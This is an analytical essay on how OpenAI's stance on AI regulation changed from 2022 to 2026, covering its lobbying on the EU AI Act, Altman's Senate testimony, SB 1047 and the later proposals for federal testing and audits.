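*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME on 20 June 2023, five weeks after the hearing, reported that OpenAI had been asking European officials to ease parts of the EU's AI Act. Perrigo drew on documents he had obtained from the European Commission, the EU's executive, through freedom of information requests. Altman had spent the previous month touring world capitals and calling for global AI regulation.

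### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

The Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, regulated AI mainly by use. Uses such as screening job applicants fell into a high-risk category, which carried the strictest requirements short of a ban, including traceability and human oversight. Some drafts would have treated general-purpose AI, which has no single use, as high-risk from the start.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk and that more systems would be classed that way by default. An official who was not authorised to speak told Perrigo that OpenAI, like other technology companies, had seemed afraid of overregulation but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

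Three months later, OpenAI gave its views in a seven-page White Paper for officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments. OpenAI wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that people could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had likewise argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that choose a high-risk use, not on those that build the underlying model.

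OpenAI also wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. It thought the Act's separate rules on labelling AI content were enough. The first draft treated all uses in education and employment as high-risk, and OpenAI asked for exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions for a person to choose from. It also wanted to make safety updates quickly, without first going through a long official assessment.

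At another meeting, on 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and explained the importance of "learning by operating", its phrase for releasing models and adjusting them as people use them. It told officials that instructions could make a model refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Researchers had already shown that carefully worded prompts could bypass such refusals.

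Altman was blunter in public. About a week after the Senate hearing, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

Two European campaigners read the White Paper for Perrigo. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights thought OpenAI had used talk of public benefit to hide a financial interest in weaker rules. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but didn't want them to become a legal minimum. "What they're saying is basically: trust us to self-regulate," he said. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments, that the draft had since changed a lot, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

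### Was it hypocrisy?

Leufer's criticism is the hardest to answer. OpenAI had described its safeguards at length in the White Paper and suggested that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Altman then told the senators that the law should require such safeguards.

But OpenAI sent the White Paper eight months before the hearing, before it had released ChatGPT, and it could have changed its mind since. It was also seeking amendments to the Act, not opposing all of it. The high-risk label would have applied to GPT-3 however weak the model was, though the Act lets companies check their own compliance for most high-risk uses. Altman's licence would have applied only to models more powerful than those then on sale, but an agency could have refused to grant it. Someone could sincerely want light rules for GPT-3 and a government veto over far more powerful models.

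Still, the two positions were convenient for OpenAI, which wanted the strictest rules in both Washington and Brussels to exempt the products it was selling at the time. The difference in dates also doesn't excuse Altman's threat to leave Europe, since he made it after the hearing.

### How the requests compare with the Act

Perrigo wrote that several of OpenAI's proposals had made it into the "final text" of the Act. He was referring to the text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023, its position for negotiations with the member governments. The EU adopted the Act a year later, after substantial changes.

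The adopted Act does not make general-purpose models high-risk by default. A company that turns one into a tool for screening job applicants generally takes on the high-risk duties itself, much as Microsoft and Google had wanted. But the Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Altman had described this kind of computing threshold to Jon Ossoff, but as a trigger for licensing. Under the Act, the developer must notify the Commission but doesn't need its permission to release the model, although the Commission can later order it off the market.

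The Act omits the amendment on human-seeming content and relies on labelling, as OpenAI had suggested. Education and employment remain on the high-risk list, but systems that do not materially influence a decision are exempt unless they profile people. Leufer told Perrigo that the 2023 version of this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

Chander's verdict on the Parliament's text, "They got what they asked for", is therefore mostly true of the adopted Act as well, though OpenAI also got duties it had not asked for. The documents show that OpenAI made requests and that lawmakers later made similar changes, but not that the requests caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had been lobbying in the same direction, and late in 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for lighter rules on the underlying models. Some of the requests were also sensible enough that officials could have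 reached the same view on their own, since few people would put software that drafts job descriptions in the same category as software that rejects applicants.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the original date for most of the high-risk requirements. OpenAI signed the code of practice that spells out these duties, and in May 2026 it published a framework explaining how its practices fit the code and a similar California law (OpenAI, 2026). The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk requirements. In September 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that Brussels had agreed to scale back its rules. OpenAI's models thus came under binding European rules sooner than many systems in the high-risk category, which OpenAI had tried to avoid.

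### What became of licensing in Washington

Blumenthal and Hawley took up the idea of a licence within four months. Their framework, a short outline published on 8 September 2023, proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. Altman had wanted licences only for more powerful models, so the senators' version would have immediately covered OpenAI's main product. It also covered models for uses such as facial recognition and included the right to sue that Hawley had wanted. The body's staff would have had to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture.

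Congress never turned the outline into law. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill that would have required developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing, but not to obtain a licence. The 2023 framework's failure is poor evidence about OpenAI's lobbying, because the outline contained little specific text for companies to weaken.

California's SB 1047 bill was a better test. It would have required developers of the largest models to share their safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023, so OpenAI could call its position consistent. But no federal law was in prospect, so the practical result of its argument was no law.

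By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for less regulation at the federal level too. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, proposed to the new Trump administration that companies and the government cooperate voluntarily, and that companies get relief from state laws OpenAI considered burdensome (Lehane, 2025).

### "Disastrous"

People who say Altman reversed himself usually cite his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Tech Policy Press summarised him as saying that it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, repeated this in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asked whether OpenAI planned not to vet its own systems.

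Altman was answering a narrower question, about government approval rather than testing. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, asked how harmful it would be for America to go "down the road of the EU" and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to an automatic transcript on Coconote.

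It was still a reversal, since a licence is a form of prior approval and Altman had asked for one two years earlier. The word "heavy-handed" left him room to defend a lighter version, but he did not. He also did not correct Cruz about Europe, where the EU's AI Act requires no prior approval for general-purpose models. Altman later complained to another senator that OpenAI's new products reached the EU late because of a "long process before a model can go out". The Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect, so the delays he described were probably due more to other European laws, such as those on privacy.

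Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that no one on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. "Some policy is good", he added, but he had become more afraid of it going too far as he "learned more about how the world works". He was nervous about the government setting standards too early, but content for it to adopt standards the industry had worked out. That would have given companies much of the agenda-setting power that critics in 2023 had feared they would gain.

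Microsoft also changed course. It had supported licences for highly capable models in 2023, but its president, Brad Smith, now warned the committee against "pre-approval requirements". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, found no references to AI safety in Altman's testimony, compared with dozens in 2023, but noted that the hearing was about competition with China.

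### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI again proposed mandatory federal rules in June 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a plan for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before public release. Large developers would also hire outside auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

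These proposals kept the tests and outside audits that Altman had listed for John Kennedy in 2023, but dropped the licence. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup* criticised both the lack of a veto and the deadline rule. The rule matters most if Congress underfunds the office, though OpenAI was also asking for more funding.

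Altman took this position to Washington that week. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed he would argue against requiring government approval for new models. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026) called this consistent with OpenAI's earlier resistance to such approval. It was consistent with OpenAI's position in 2025, but not with what Altman told the Senate in 2023.

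OpenAI said it would comply with an executive order that Donald Trump had just signed, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). The order asked companies to submit powerful new models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. Semafor reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also commented on a draft of the review process, so the companies under review helped shape it.

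The review was voluntary, but OpenAI soon found it hard to ignore. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that later in June the administration asked the company to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model and approved access customer by customer. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" when he announced it, and the administration cleared a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the emerging system "de facto licensing". It noted that the government had also used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, with no explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy.

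For a few weeks, OpenAI was subject to something like the licence Altman had once requested, and he did not welcome it. This does not prove he was insincere in 2023, because he had proposed an agency with set standards, not case-by-case decisions by the White House. By September he was calling the review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

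OpenAI was also promoting what it called "reverse federalism". Under this plan, states would pass matching laws that together formed a national standard, and Congress would then adopt it and override state laws on the same risks. In the July essay *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) named safety plans, incident reports and independent audits as the core of such laws. He warned states against "policy creep" beyond that core and argued that they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

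By 9 September OpenAI had gone further. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed four more Californian bills, including one to designate organisations qualified to assess AI risks. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before. He asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, and said OpenAI would support serious bills even if it would have written them differently. Six days later he backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as OpenAI's first support for such a federal mandate. OpenAI had already proposed these audits in June, so the new step was supporting a bill that would require them.

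Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) overstated how sudden the September change was. OpenAI did not reverse its position on government approval. Lehane referred Congress back to the June plan, under which the government tests a model but cannot stop its release. He did call for shared standards on when development "should slow or stop", but did not say that a regulator should enforce them.

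### OpenAI's reasons

To explain OpenAI's new urgency, Lehane cited Astra's abilities and early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, which could lead to systems that improve themselves without human direction. On approval, the June plan warned against a "single institutional gatekeeper" and against discouraging gradual release, which OpenAI considers a way to learn about risks.

Another explanation is political. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quoted, asked what had changed between Altman's two Senate appearances, and Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The mood had changed again by June 2026. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, told Semafor that the public had "turned against AI", and a person familiar with the industry's thinking said companies were growing impatient as states moved ahead of Congress. A company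 that already has to follow several state laws loses little by supporting a federal version, and gains if Congress overrides the rest. But the models had also become much more capable, so the timing fits both explanations.

### Why the record counts differently for entrenchment and dilution

OpenAI stopped asking for a demanding licence. It sought lighter duties in Brussels, opposed SB 1047, and by 2025 was rejecting the prior approval that critics had expected to protect it from competitors. An agency that couldn't refuse approval would also have much less power to keep openly released models off the market. This is evidence against the charge that OpenAI had a lasting aim of entrenching itself, though it does not rule out that Altman had that aim in May 2023.

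The same conduct is evidence that OpenAI sought to weaken regulation, most clearly in Europe and in its opposition to SB 1047. The record for 2026 is more mixed, because OpenAI backed audits and reporting duties with real costs but opposed the one power that would let a regulator stop it. A federal law that overrides state laws could strengthen regulation by bringing rules to states that have none, or weaken it by preventing California from going further.

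Weak rules can also favour incumbents. If the duties in Europe fall on whoever uses a model for a high-risk purpose, they fall partly on OpenAI's customers, many of them much smaller than OpenAI. In its June plan, OpenAI asked federal agencies to stop using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Because CAISI already tests OpenAI's models, this would hinder a newcomer or a foreign developer more than OpenAI. Lehane denied wanting to entrench incumbents and said the safety requirements should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". A law limited to those laboratories would spare start-ups, but its effect on a well-funded newcomer would depend on how quickly CAISI could test its model.
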